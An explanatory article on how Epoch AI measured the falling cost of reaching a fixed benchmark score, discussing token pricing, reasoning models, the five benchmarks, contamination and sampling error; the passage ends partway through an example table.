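# How Epoch AI measured the falling cost of a fixed level of AI performance

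## What the study measured, and why token prices do not show it

Fixed-performance cost is the lowest cost per question at which an available AI model reaches a set score on a standard test. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, call it the "price of thought". In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), they found that it had fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023.

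Their report came out in September 2026. The economist Alex Tabarrok had quoted it by 23 September, in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026). Roodman and Lynette Bye published a shorter summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), on 28 September. The data and code are in the inference-cost repository on GitHub, and a companion page has more plots and tables.

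Elliot Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, describes the period as the past three years, while Roodman and Bye describe it as five years in one place and three in another. The benchmark measurements cover the three years. For the earlier period, back to OpenAI's full release of GPT-3 in November 2021, Roodman and Bye rely on what they call coarser evidence, which they think points to the same rate.

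Roodman and Bye's main example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. They estimate that OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on it for an average of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, which did as well for $0.0004 per question. They put the drop at 725-fold (the rounded prices give 750). They date o3 to 31 January 2025, the day OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini; the full o3 followed in April. If they measured the full model, the same drop took about two and a half months less.

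### Tokens, list prices and reasoning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each often a word or part of a word. Training produces the model, and inference means running the trained model to get an answer. A developer can spread the cost of training over every later use of the model. Inference costs money each time, as Epoch AI notes in an essay on how long that burden will last.

Companies that sell access to models publish a list price in dollars per million tokens. They usually set one rate for input tokens, the text that the customer sends, and a higher one for output tokens, the text that the model generates. Hazy Research's *Cost Tracking*, a guide to a Stanford group's measurement software, lists OpenAI's older GPT-4o at $2.50 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, and works out the cost of a query like this:

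cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

At those rates, a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs three quarters of a cent. Real price lists include more rates than the formula does. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of models on legal documents, lists a separate rate for cached input, meaning text the provider has recently processed and can reuse. It also lists separate rates for Google's Gemini Pro when the input exceeds 200,000 tokens.

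A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Because the test stays the same, researchers can use it to compare models released years apart.

The number of output tokens matters much more with reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer, than it did with models that simply answered. OpenAI's o1 introduced the approach in 2024, and most leading developers now sell such models. They tend to score higher the longer they run, especially in mathematics, science and coding. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes this pattern as getting better results the more one spends. Providers generally bill the intermediate steps as output, even when the customer never sees them. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) found in *The Reasoning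 Tax* that these steps often account for most of an answer's cost.

Many reasoning models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how many tokens the model generates before it answers. The same model can therefore have several costs and several scores. Wani and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its "high" and "extra high" settings on GPQA Diamond and found that accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points at the higher setting. Their efficiency measure, which divides the accuracy gained over a non-reasoning model by the multiple of tokens used, fell from 1.147 to 0.683. Since the accuracy gain barely changed, this drop implies that the higher setting used roughly 70% more tokens. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) accordingly treats each combination of model and setting as a separate product. It counts leaving the setting blank as another option, because the effect of doing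 so depends on the model.

### How the price per token misleads

The list price gives the cost of a token, and a buyer wants answers. The number of tokens per answer can move in either direction while the list price stays put or falls. Take three invented models, all of which score 75% on the same benchmark, and ignore input tokens to keep the sums short:

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Output tokens per question | Cost per question |
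|---|---|---|---|
| A, the oldest | $10 | 20,000 | $0.20 |
| B, released next | $10 | 5,000 | $0.05 |
| C, the newest | $4 | 80,000 | $0.32 |

List prices show no progress from A to B and then a 60% cut with C. But the cost per question is 75% lower for B than for A, and 60% higher for C than for A. The fixed-performance cost of a 75% score drops from 20 cents to 5 cents when B comes out, and stays there when C comes out because nobody has to buy C.

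Reversals like C's occur in practice. *Switchcraft* (2026), which presents a system for sending each query to a suitable model, compared Qwen-3.5-9B with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Both cost five cents per million input tokens, and Qwen's output tokens cost less. But Qwen cost 29% more per query, based on the tokens each model actually used. Input made up 58 to 86% of the cost for most models in this test, so long chains of reasoning could raise the total cost less than they could on a hard science exam.

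*OckBench* (2025) uses the term "Overthinking Tax" for this problem, in which a model that looks cheap by its size or its price per token becomes expensive because it generates long reasoning that achieves little. On the benchmark's hardest problems, which models rarely solved, they often used a very large number of tokens and still gave wrong answers, and the buyer pays for those tokens too.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 published prices for 3,208 models and found that reasoning models had raised token use faster than token prices fell, so the price of a completed task stopped falling. Zhu's index covers a broad range of what sellers offer, whereas Roodman and Emberson follow only the cheapest model at a given score. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) also warns that hidden reasoning tokens and adjustable effort make dollars per million tokens hard to compare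 between sellers.

An earlier Epoch AI study, published by Ben Cottier and colleagues in March 2025, held the benchmark score constant but recorded the price in dollars per million tokens. That measure does not show B's improvement in the table, and it makes C look like a bargain. Measuring cost per question avoids this problem, at least for the questions on the benchmark.

### What fixed-performance cost is

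METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, explains the idea for a single model in a note on measures of ability (METR, 2026). Spending more on a model usually raises its score, so each model has a curve that relates expenditure to score. Most benchmark results give the score reached with a given budget. One can instead choose a score and find the smallest expenditure that reaches it, which METR calls "expenditure at fixed score".

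Fixed-performance cost applies the second reading to every available model and keeps the lowest answer. For a score *s* and a date *t*:

fixed-performance cost(*s*, *t*) = the smallest average cost per question among all models that score at least *s* and were available by *t*

A score that no model has reached has no cost under this definition, so the record for each score starts when the first model reaches it. This leaves out a good part of progress in AI. METR points out that new models often make the most difference at high levels of spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached on any budget. Such a jump starts a new cost record rather than lowering an existing one.

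The cost is also an average over all the questions, including those the model answers wrong. At 30 cents per question and a 75% score, each correct answer costs 40 cents. Some researchers prefer to use the cost per correct answer, which they call the "cost of pass". For a fixed score, the two measures differ by a constant factor, so they fall at the same rate.

Several similar-sounding quantities need not fall with the cost of a fixed level of performance. One is the price of the best model. A customer who always wants the most capable system keeps moving to a higher score and may never see a saving. METR quotes Hans Gundlach and colleagues as saying that a fixed capability gets much cheaper over time, while frontier performance continues to require higher spending. At any one time, the price gap between the best models and somewhat weaker ones can be wide. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier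 AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, says mid-tier models offer 90% of the flagships' capability for a sixth of the cost.

A customer's total bill depends on usage as well as price. If the cost of a question falls to a tenth and a company asks thirty times as many, its bill triples. Benjamin Dichter, in CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, expects this to be the normal case, because people find many more uses for a model that is good enough once it becomes cheap. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. The work people pay for also differs from exam questions. Skye Jacobs notes in TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) that the Epoch AI analysis does not measure the average price of every AI product or task.

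Fixed-performance cost is based on what the buyer pays, which can differ greatly from what the provider spends to run the model. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that different providers' prices for the same model often differed by a factor of ten, and estimated that many proprietary models sold at a substantial mark-up. A company with patient investors can also sell below cost. A fall in fixed-performance cost may therefore come from thinner margins as well as from better technology.

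Measuring a provider's costs requires different data. Wani and colleagues, who work at the computer maker Lenovo, calculated the cost per token for a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips. They added up the purchase, power, cooling and maintenance costs over five years, which came to $1.013 million, or about 38 cents per minute, and divided by the number of tokens the machine produced. If it produced 5,000 tokens per second, for example, the cost would be about $1.27 per million tokens. Halving the speed would double that cost, and leaving the machine idle for much of the day would raise it further. Outsiders rarely know these figures for the large AI companies, but they can look up list prices.

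### The procedure in outline

Roodman and Emberson arrived at their estimate in four steps:

1. They chose five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science and games of skill.
2. They set performance levels on those benchmarks, meaning scores to hold constant over time, such as 81.25% on GPQA Diamond.
3. For each level they looked for the cheapest way to reach it at different dates.
4. They fitted a trend to these lowest costs to estimate how fast they fell.

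## Choosing the five benchmarks

Roodman and Bye's summary names only two of the five benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and chess. TechSpot adds FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The other two, which neither article names, are probably OTIS Mock AIME 2024–2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Mystery Game Puzzles, which works like the chess test but uses a game that Epoch AI keeps secret.

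This is an inference. Roodman and Bye give one range of rates for "game-based puzzles" and another for mathematics problems, which suggests at least two benchmarks of each kind. With GPQA Diamond, that makes five. The only game puzzles in the list of tests that Epoch AI runs itself are chess puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles. The second mathematics benchmark is less certain, because the list also includes MATH Level 5, an easier set, and shows FrontierMath's hardest tier separately.

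| Benchmark | Number of questions | Form of the answer | Score from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | One of four options | 25% |
| FrontierMath | 300 in Tiers 1–3, 50 in Tier 4 (version 1) | A number or other mathematical object | Close to 0% |
| Chess Puzzles | 100 | One move | About 3% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (probable) | 45 | A whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Mystery Game Puzzles (probable) | 100 | One move | Depends on the secret game |

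The chess figure assumes that a position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, which is typical for the middle of a game.

### What the questions look like

GPQA Diamond consists of science questions designed so that a clever person from another field could not answer them even with a web search. The model works through the problem and then gives a letter. Epoch AI gives no points if the letter is not in the required format, and for this reason three older open models averaged 13 to 15%, well below the score from guessing. Such strict marking can make a weak, cheap model look worse than it is.

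Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning the leading models score too close to full marks for the test to separate them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the company's testing methods, lists GPQA among "Legacy Evaluations".

A quarter of the marks on GPQA Diamond are available for nothing. For its general index of AI capabilities, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing earns zero. The usual formula is:

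adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) ÷ (100% − guessing score)

TechSpot reports that Epoch AI tracked a level of 81.25% on GPQA Diamond, while Roodman and Bye give 75% as the score that o3 could reach. These may well be the same level on different scales, because a raw score of 81.25% becomes exactly 75% when adjusted for guessing on four-choice questions.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's own benchmark of expert-level problems. Mathematicians wrote them, and a program can check the answers. The difficulty rises from Tier 1 to Tier 4, which contains research-level problems.

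There are two versions of FrontierMath, and neither Roodman and Bye nor TechSpot specifies which one the cost estimates use. Epoch AI puts the error rate of version 1 at 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4, and it lowers the maximum possible score accordingly, to about 57% on the first three tiers. These errors do limited harm to a cost trend as long as every model takes the same version, because the faulty questions lower every model's score. Mixing the versions would distort the trend much more. A model that scored 40% on version 1 might score about 70% on a corrected test, because 40 is 70% of 57. If researchers had tested older models on version 1 and newer ones on version 2, the cost of a 60% score would appear to drop suddenly even if nothing had become cheaper.

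The problems in Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* are easier than FrontierMath's. Students in a training programme for mathematics olympiads wrote them as practice for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a three-hour exam with 15 problems. Epoch AI uses three of these practice exams, which have 45 problems in total. Three of the problems include a picture, which models receive as the code that draws it. A second AI model compares the final answer with the correct one. According to AI World's *GPT-5 leads in key math reasoning benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 87% in August 2025, so the models of 2026 have had little room to improve.

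In Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), the model receives a position as a line of text and has to find the best move. A program made the puzzles by playing six random moves for each side and then letting Stockfish, a leading chess engine, continue at a randomly chosen strength. Afterwards, Stockfish searched the game at full strength for positions with a single best move that the player had missed. The program threw out positions where that move was an obvious capture.

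These puzzles are hard for people too. Epoch AI gave 20 of them to each of five players, most with US ratings between 1700 and 2400. The two best players solved 75% and the others solved between 40% and 50%, though their puzzles were somewhat harder than average. When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40%.

Version 2 of the chess test came out on 14 October 2026, after the cost report, so Roodman and Emberson must have used an earlier version. Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, reviewed the test favourably that month, but found that several configurations of Anthropic's Claude often used up their whole token allowance without submitting a move. These runs cost a lot and score nothing, so the model looks weaker and more expensive than it might in normal use. Generality Labs also found that the allowance varied within a single version of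 the test. Epoch AI says version 2 fixes the major issues and gives broadly similar scores.

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) has the same structure, with 100 mid-game positions that each have one best move. Epoch AI describes the game only as a variant of a well-known one, and withholds the prompt, the positions and the models' responses. It gives no credit for an illegal move or for a response in which it cannot find a valid move.

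### What a cost measurement needs from a benchmark

To follow costs since 2023, researchers need results for many models from the whole period, including small ones, because any of them might be the cheapest to reach a given score. The benchmark can be newer than the models. Mystery Game Puzzles dates from July 2026, but Epoch AI could run it on a model from 2023 if the developer or another company still offered that model. But some old models are no longer available. For the new version of its chess test, Epoch AI re-ran "every model we could". If a cheap early model is missing, the early cost looks too high and the later fall looks too steep.

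Calculating the cost per question also requires knowing how many tokens each model used. Epoch AI records this when it runs a test itself, but a developer's announcement of a new model often gives only the score.

Even scores for the same model on the same benchmark may not be comparable if different organizations ran the tests. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI thinks differences in test settings explain the gap, though it cannot say exactly which ones. If a researcher combined developers' scores with Epoch AI's, a ten-point difference could easily make a model appear to reach a performance level that it had missed, or miss one that it had reached.

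Models' scores also have to spread out between guessing and full marks, as they do on GPQA Diamond. In the data for Epoch AI's earlier study of token prices, GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 50% that November. By 2026 the best models were near full marks, so one can follow the cost of many intermediate scores for years. Leading models solved under 2% of FrontierMath's problems when it came out in November 2024, so there was no cost to record for most scores in 2023 or 2024.

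Saturation is a smaller problem for measuring cost than for ranking the best models. Once several models score 95% on GPQA Diamond, it is little help in identifying the most capable one. It can still show the cheapest way to score 75%, and new small models can keep lowering that cost. But a saturated test has no harder levels left to track, so over time it covers only abilities that have been available for a while.

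Small tests also give noisy scores. On a test with 100 questions, a model that gets about half of them right can easily score five points higher or lower on a second attempt. Looking for the cheapest model above a fixed score makes this worse, because it favors cheap models that had a lucky run. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and Mock AIME, which brings the typical error from this randomness below two points even on the 45-question test.

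Roodman and Bye do not explain why the cost study uses these five benchmarks, but Epoch AI has explained why it began running some of them. It started with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 because they were convenient to run, not yet saturated and popular with other researchers. It added Mock AIME when models began to reach top scores on MATH Level 5, and FrontierMath as a test of extremely difficult mathematics. Epoch AI admits that chess has little broader significance but thinks chess puzzles plausibly test planning and spatial reasoning. The puzzles are also cheap to make, and a model can usually answer one in a single call.

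These reasons are sensible, but they favour tests whose questions have short answers that a computer can mark. The cost measurement requires running hundreds of models, and such tests are cheap to run on that many.

### What the five leave out

The five benchmarks consist of self-contained text problems that require short answers. They do not test whether a model can navigate a large software project, use a web browser, write a good report or work on a task for days.

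The 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's capabilities index include tests of such abilities, among them SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), OSWorld (operating a computer), the Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) and a test of creative writing. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a comparable study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, used SWE-bench Verified as well as GPQA Diamond and OTIS Mock AIME, so the falling cost of at least some software work can be measured.

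The cost of a fixed level of performance is harder to measure on long tasks than on exam questions. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, may use very different numbers of tokens from one attempt to the next. Its score also depends on the software around it, so researchers would have to decide whether to keep that software fixed or let it improve along with the models. Long reports also have no answer key. In its May article, Epoch AI suggested that the next generation of benchmarks should give up at least one feature of older ones, such as text-only questions, short tasks or easy grading, and accepted that this would take more time and money.

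Models still perform much worse on professional work than on exam questions. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presented a benchmark covering fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. The best model scored 12% on it in November 2026, six months after Epoch AI had declared GPQA saturated. The two benchmarks measure different things, and Kan and colleagues designed theirs to be very hard. But a buyer who needs work at that level cannot yet get it reliably at any price, so a 13-fold annual fall in the cost of exam answers is of limited use to them.

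A reader called Mira raised a related objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. Mira argues that the cost of reaching a benchmark score covers only "cognition", while a company that uses AI for open-ended work also pays for retries, the software that runs the model, checking, and a person to approve the result. Mira expects the total to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

A hypothetical example shows why this is plausible. Suppose the AI's part of a task costs $10 and a person's check costs $20. If the AI's part becomes 13 times cheaper in a year, it costs 77 cents, and the total cost falls from $30 to $20.77, or by 31%. Another year at the same rate saves only 71 cents more, because almost all of the remaining cost is the person's time.

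Mira offers no data, and the size of the effect must differ a lot between tasks. Retries use tokens, so they get cheaper as the model gets cheaper. A programmer can often check code by running tests, and AI models can take over part of the checking. For a long time to come, someone will probably still have to read a legal opinion or a medical decision carefully. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, which fits Mira's expectation, but Zhu attributes this to longer reasoning, not to human checking.

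Roodman and Bye concede some of this. They call benchmarks "an imperfect proxy for what AI actually costs in the market" and say that readers should not take the numbers as exact, though they believe the numbers are reasonably representative. That seems fair for short problems with a definite answer, but the five benchmarks provide hardly any evidence either way about long projects.

### Contamination and tuning to a test

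Even on exam questions, contamination can make a score misleading. Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Epoch AI warns that contamination could inflate scores, especially on MATH Level 5, because many developers have trained their models on mathematical material that may overlap with it.

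Suppose a small, cheap model can solve 60% of the questions on GPQA Diamond without having memorized any answers. It would score 75% if it had memorized the answers to three eighths of them, about 74 questions, and solved 60% of the rest. It might also use fewer tokens, since recalling an answer takes less reasoning than deriving one. The model would then look like a very cheap way to score 75%, although it would still score only 60% on new questions of the same difficulty.

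Roodman and Emberson's method looks for the cheapest model at each score, so a single contaminated model can set the record, which then stands until a cheaper model reaches that score. The same model would make little difference in an average over many models.

However, contamination makes the measured decline too fast only if its effect has grown over time. If it lowered the recorded costs by the same proportion in 2023 and 2026, the rate of decline would be unaffected. There is some reason to expect growth with GPQA Diamond and Mock AIME, since copies and discussions of published questions accumulate on the internet. But large models tend to memorise more of their training data than small ones, so leaked questions may have raised the scores of the expensive models as well. Zhu found that leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly affected the ranking of models but changed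 the price index considerably, so a stable ranking does not guarantee that the costs are right.

Tuning to a test is different because the developer need not have seen the actual questions. It can train a model on thousands of similar ones until the model is very good at that type of problem and not much better at anything else. This is an attractive way to improve a small model, which has less capacity for general knowledge. The model would also do well on new questions of the same type, but a buyer can't rely on its score as a sign of general scientific ability.

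The five benchmarks differ in how well they are protected against these problems. GPQA Diamond and the OTIS exams are public. Epoch AI puts its records of models' answers behind a CAPTCHA to keep bots from collecting them as training data, but this cannot remove copies that are already elsewhere. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of FrontierMath private. However, it has disclosed that OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and has access to most of them. OpenAI has said that it does not train on them.

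The chess positions were new when Epoch AI made them, so models from before December 2025 could not have trained on them. It would be easy to tune a model for the puzzles, though, because anyone can generate more with the program Epoch AI has published. Epoch AI says it keeps the other game secret to prevent this kind of preparation.

If the secret game is among the five, it allows a rough check on the effect of tuning. Developers could have trained their models on chess puzzles but would have struggled to do so for a game they could not identify, so heavy tuning should have made the cost of chess scores fall much faster. According to Roodman and Bye, costs on the game puzzles all fell by 39 to 43% per quarter, a narrow range which suggests that tuning to chess had little effect. There is no such check for mathematics, where costs fell faster. Developers train their models heavily on competition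 problems, so some of the faster decline may come from tuning. It may also reflect real progress, because programs can check mathematical answers automatically, which lets developers train on far more problems than in most other subjects.

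## Setting the performance levels

Researchers need to track the price of each performance level separately, because otherwise they cannot tell a change in price from a change in quality. Suppose an old model scores 40% on a test for 1 cent per question, and a new one scores 80% for 4 cents. The new model costs more per question and more per percentage point. But a buyer who needs 80% can now get it, which was not possible before at any price, and a buyer who needs 40% still pays 1 cent.

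Researchers could hold the model constant instead, as statistical agencies do when they compare the price of a software product with its price a month earlier. Zhu tried both approaches on prices per token from 2025 to 2026. The price of the same model fell by about 10% a year, while the price of a constant level of capability fell by about 52%. The first figure excludes the savings buyers make by switching to a cheaper model of the same quality.

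Zhu's index combines many benchmarks into one scale of ability, and its result depends on the distances between models on that scale. This is why leaving out the possibly contaminated benchmarks shifted the estimated rate by two thirds, even though the ranking hardly changed. A fixed score on one benchmark is less sensitive to these distances, because it only matters whether a model reaches that score.

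### Why one level is not enough

In practice, the cost of reaching a score falls by different factors for different scores, so a single level does not show the whole trend. For example, a developer may find a way to make easy questions very cheap to answer while hard ones still need long reasoning, or the reverse. One level would be enough if each new generation of models cut the cost of every score by the same factor. METR describes this case as a curve of score against spending that shifts sideways without changing shape.

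Epoch AI's March 2025 study of token prices set its performance levels at the scores of well-known models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, one level was GPT-3's score of 43.9%, and any model that scored at least that much qualified. On GPQA Diamond, the price of matching GPT-4 fell 40-fold a year. Across all the levels on six benchmarks, the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year (42% to 82% per quarter), so a study that used a single level could have reported almost any rate in that range.

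Levels based on named models are easy to explain, since most readers have some idea of what GPT-4 could do. However, they include any luck in the named model's test result. If GPT-4 had happened to score three points above its usual result, every later model would have had to match a score that GPT-4 itself would usually miss. A round number chosen in advance does not have this problem.

A single level also provides little data, because its lowest cost changes only when a cheaper qualifying model comes out, which may happen just a few times in two years. One unusual model can therefore determine much of the slope. Adding levels helps, but their data overlap, because a model that scores 82% also qualifies at 75%, 60% and 45%. If it is cheap enough, it lowers the minimum cost at all of them on the same day.

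The mix of levels also affects the average rate of decline. Costs tend to fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a level, so a study with many newly reached levels will find a faster decline than one with mostly old levels.

### The 75% and 81.25% levels

Roodman and Bye do not list the performance levels behind the 13-fold figure or explain how they spaced them. The only known figures are 75% and 81.25% on GPQA Diamond. These may be the same level, with 81.25% as the raw score and 75% as the score corrected for guessing.

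A model that knows the answers to 75% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest should get a quarter of its guesses right. That adds 6.25 percentage points, for a total of 81.25%, which is three quarters of the way from the guessing score of 25% to full marks.

| Score corrected for guessing | Raw score | Correct answers needed out of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 50 |
| 25% | 43.75% | 87 |
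| 50% | 62.5% | 124 |
| 75% | 81.25% | 161 |
| 100% | 100% | 198 |

Neither Roodman and Bye nor TechSpot mentions a correction for guessing, so the match could be a coincidence. A series of raw score levels spaced 6.25 points apart would also include both 75% and 81.25%. If 75% is a raw score, a model needs 149 correct answers to reach it, 12 fewer than for 81.25%.

Correcting for guessing does not change the cost of reaching a given level. A corrected score of 75% and a raw score of 81.25% are the same threshold, and the same models exceed it. But the correction can affect which levels are chosen. Levels spaced evenly from 10% to 90% on the raw scale would include 10% and 20%, which are worse than guessing. Spacing them evenly on the corrected scale avoids this. It also makes GPQA Diamond somewhat more comparable with the mathematics tests, where guessing earns almost nothing, although 75%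 may still be far harder to reach on one test than on another.

The corrected score only approximates a model's knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess correctly half the time, and one that tends to pick a plausible wrong answer may do worse than chance.

Both levels are high by human standards. Experts in the relevant field got 65% on GPQA's questions and skilled non-experts got 34%, according to GPQA's creators, whom Belshaw quotes in a collection of online reading. Those figures come from a larger set of questions than the 198 in the Diamond version, so the comparison is rough.

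Both are also fairly recent. In Epoch AI's records of GPQA Diamond scores, Anthropic's Claude 2 got 35% in July 2023, Claude 3 Opus got 47% in February 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini got 60% in September 2024, and xAI's Grok 4 got 87% in July 2025. No model had reached 75% in 2023 or for most of 2024, so there was no cost to record for that score. Evidence from GPQA Diamond about how costs fell in those years must therefore come from lower levels, and the most widely quoted example covers only the last year and a half of the period.

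### How sampling error blurs a level

A test score is an estimate of ability, and some of it is luck. The standard error gives the typical size of that luck. If a model has a probability *p* of getting each of *n* questions right, and the questions are independent, the formula is:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the standard error at a level of 81.25% is √(0.8125 × 0.1875 ÷ 198), or 2.8 percentage points. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 81.25% would usually score between about 76% and 87% on a single run, and would score below the level about half the time.

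Weaker models can also qualify by chance. A model that would score 78% in the long run has about a 15% chance of getting the required 161 answers right in a single run. If ten equally cheap models of that ability each took the test once, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one would qualify. The cost record would then show a price for 81.25% at which buyers could get only 78%. A model that would score 84% in the long run has about a 13% chance of failing, but this distorts the record less if another model at a similar price passes.

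The error is larger on shorter tests. The table shows the error for a score of 50%, where it is greatest. The FrontierMath count comes from Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which leaves out the 12 public problems.

| Benchmark | Questions | Value of one question (points) | Standard error at 50%, single run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (version 1, all tiers) | 338 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
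| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Chess Puzzles | 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 alone | 50 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (probable) | 45 | 2.2 | 7.5 |

Mock AIME has the fewest questions of the five tests, if the study includes it. At a score of 81.25%, a single run has a standard error of 5.8 percentage points, about twice that of GPQA Diamond. If the study uses another mathematics test instead, the smallest test is probably one of the 100-question game tests, with a standard error of 3.9 points at the same score.

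Repeating a test reduces the error caused by a model giving different answers on different attempts. At the 81.25% level, Epoch AI's usual 16 runs divide this error by four, to at most 0.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.5 on Mock AIME. The 78% model would then almost never qualify through lucky answers.

Repeating a test does not correct for a skewed choice of questions. A model that is strong in organic chemistry will do well on every run of a test that happens to contain a lot of organic chemistry. This matters less for a cost trend than for a claim about general ability, because every model answers the same questions, and a set that is too hard or too easy affects them all. The choice of questions still gives particular models some advantage.

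When Epoch AI compares its own GPQA Diamond result with developers' claims, it treats the result as an average with a standard error. It warns that the standard error would not capture a systematic bias in its testing. For example, if a prompt suits some models better than others, more runs will make the result more precise but won't remove the bias.

A small error in the score can cause a large error in the cost. Suppose a model gets 160 questions right at its medium reasoning effort, for 1 cent per question, and 163 right at high effort, for 3 cents. Only the second result reaches 81.25%, so the recorded cost is 3 cents. One more correct answer at medium effort would have cut it to 1 cent. This can easily happen near the top of a model's range, where much more reasoning adds very little accuracy.

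Lucky results tend to make recorded costs too low. This would not affect the trend if the error stayed the same size over time. But if researchers test more cheap models in later years, a lucky result becomes more likely, and costs appear to fall somewhat faster than they did.

### Levels that are too low

A program that picks letters at random scores about 25% on GPQA Diamond at practically no cost, so the cost of reaching that level cannot fall. Levels slightly above 25% have much the same problem, because a random guesser's score has a standard error of 3.1 points on a single run and will sometimes reach 28% or 30%.

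Weak models do not reliably match random guessing, partly because they make formatting errors. Epoch AI found that most models trained with fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations struggled to beat chance on GPQA Diamond. A model may reach a very low performance level because it follows formatting instructions, so reaching that level is weak evidence of its knowledge of science. GPT-4's score of 33%, which the March 2025 study used as a level, is only about 11% after correction for guessing.

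A level can also be too low because models reached it long before the data begin. The data then include only the slower decline in cost that followed the early, rapid fall. Such a level would start with several models already above it and a cost of a small fraction of a cent, which would then fall slowly. Including many of these levels would make the average decline look too slow.

The price of reading the question also limits how far the cost can fall. At 5 cents per million input tokens, the rate for some small models in 2026, a 250-token question costs $0.0000125 to read. Even a model that answers with a single letter can cost hardly any less than that. Once the cost of reaching a performance level is close to this limit, better reasoning methods save almost nothing, and the cost can fall only as fast as the price of input tokens.

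### Levels that are too high

At the high end of the scale, only a few models score well enough for their costs to be compared. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models, ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on 1 September 2026 with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. Only two models in that ranking would have reached a level of 95%. The standard error at 95% is about 1.5 points on a single run, twice the gap between first and third place, so chance could easily have determined which models reached that level.

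Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are close to the maximum. If every tester did the same, no one would record a cheap model that reached 95% next year, and the cost would appear to stop falling.

A performance level with only one qualifying model has a single price, which isn't enough to calculate a slope. With two or three models, the price usually stays flat and then drops suddenly. TechSpot describes a similar pattern for FrontierMath, where costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then fell sharply in mid-2026. This may be because only expensive models could solve enough of the problems until a cheaper one could too.

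The measured rate for such a level depends heavily on when the data end. Suppose the first model to reach it costs $1 per question in June 2025, and no cheaper model reaches it until June 2026, when one does so for 4 cents. A study that ended in May 2026 would find no decline, while one that ended a month later would find a 25-fold fall in a year. Epoch AI had a similar problem in March 2025, because the fastest declines in its study had all occurred within the previous year and it was unsure whether they would last.

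## Finding the cheapest model that reaches each level

To find the cheapest model that reaches a score, researchers first calculate the cost of each test result. They run a model on every question in the benchmark, multiply the number of input and output tokens by their list prices, and divide the total by the number of questions.

A few long answers can greatly raise this average. Suppose a model uses 1,000 output tokens on each of 180 GPQA Diamond questions and 40,000 on each of the other 18. The average is about 4,500 tokens per question, and the 18 long answers account for 80% of all the output tokens. If the model gets most of those 18 wrong anyway, a developer can make it much cheaper to run, at almost the same score, by training it to stop sooner on such questions.

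The token counts have to come from actual runs. Zou (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more to use. When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. Averaging over 198 questions removes most of this variation, and repeating the runs removes more.

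### The lowest cost to date

The lowest cost to date is the fixed-performance cost of a score as it stood on a given date. It can fall or stay the same, but it never rises. This invented example follows two levels, 75% and 70%, through five releases:

| Release | Model | Score | Cost per question | Lowest cost to date for 75% | Lowest cost to date for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A | 76% | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
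| April 2025 | B | 72% | $0.02 | $0.30 | $0.02 |
| July 2025 | C | 79% | $0.09 | $0.09 | $0.02 |
| October 2025 | D | 88% | $0.40 | $0.09 | $0.02 |
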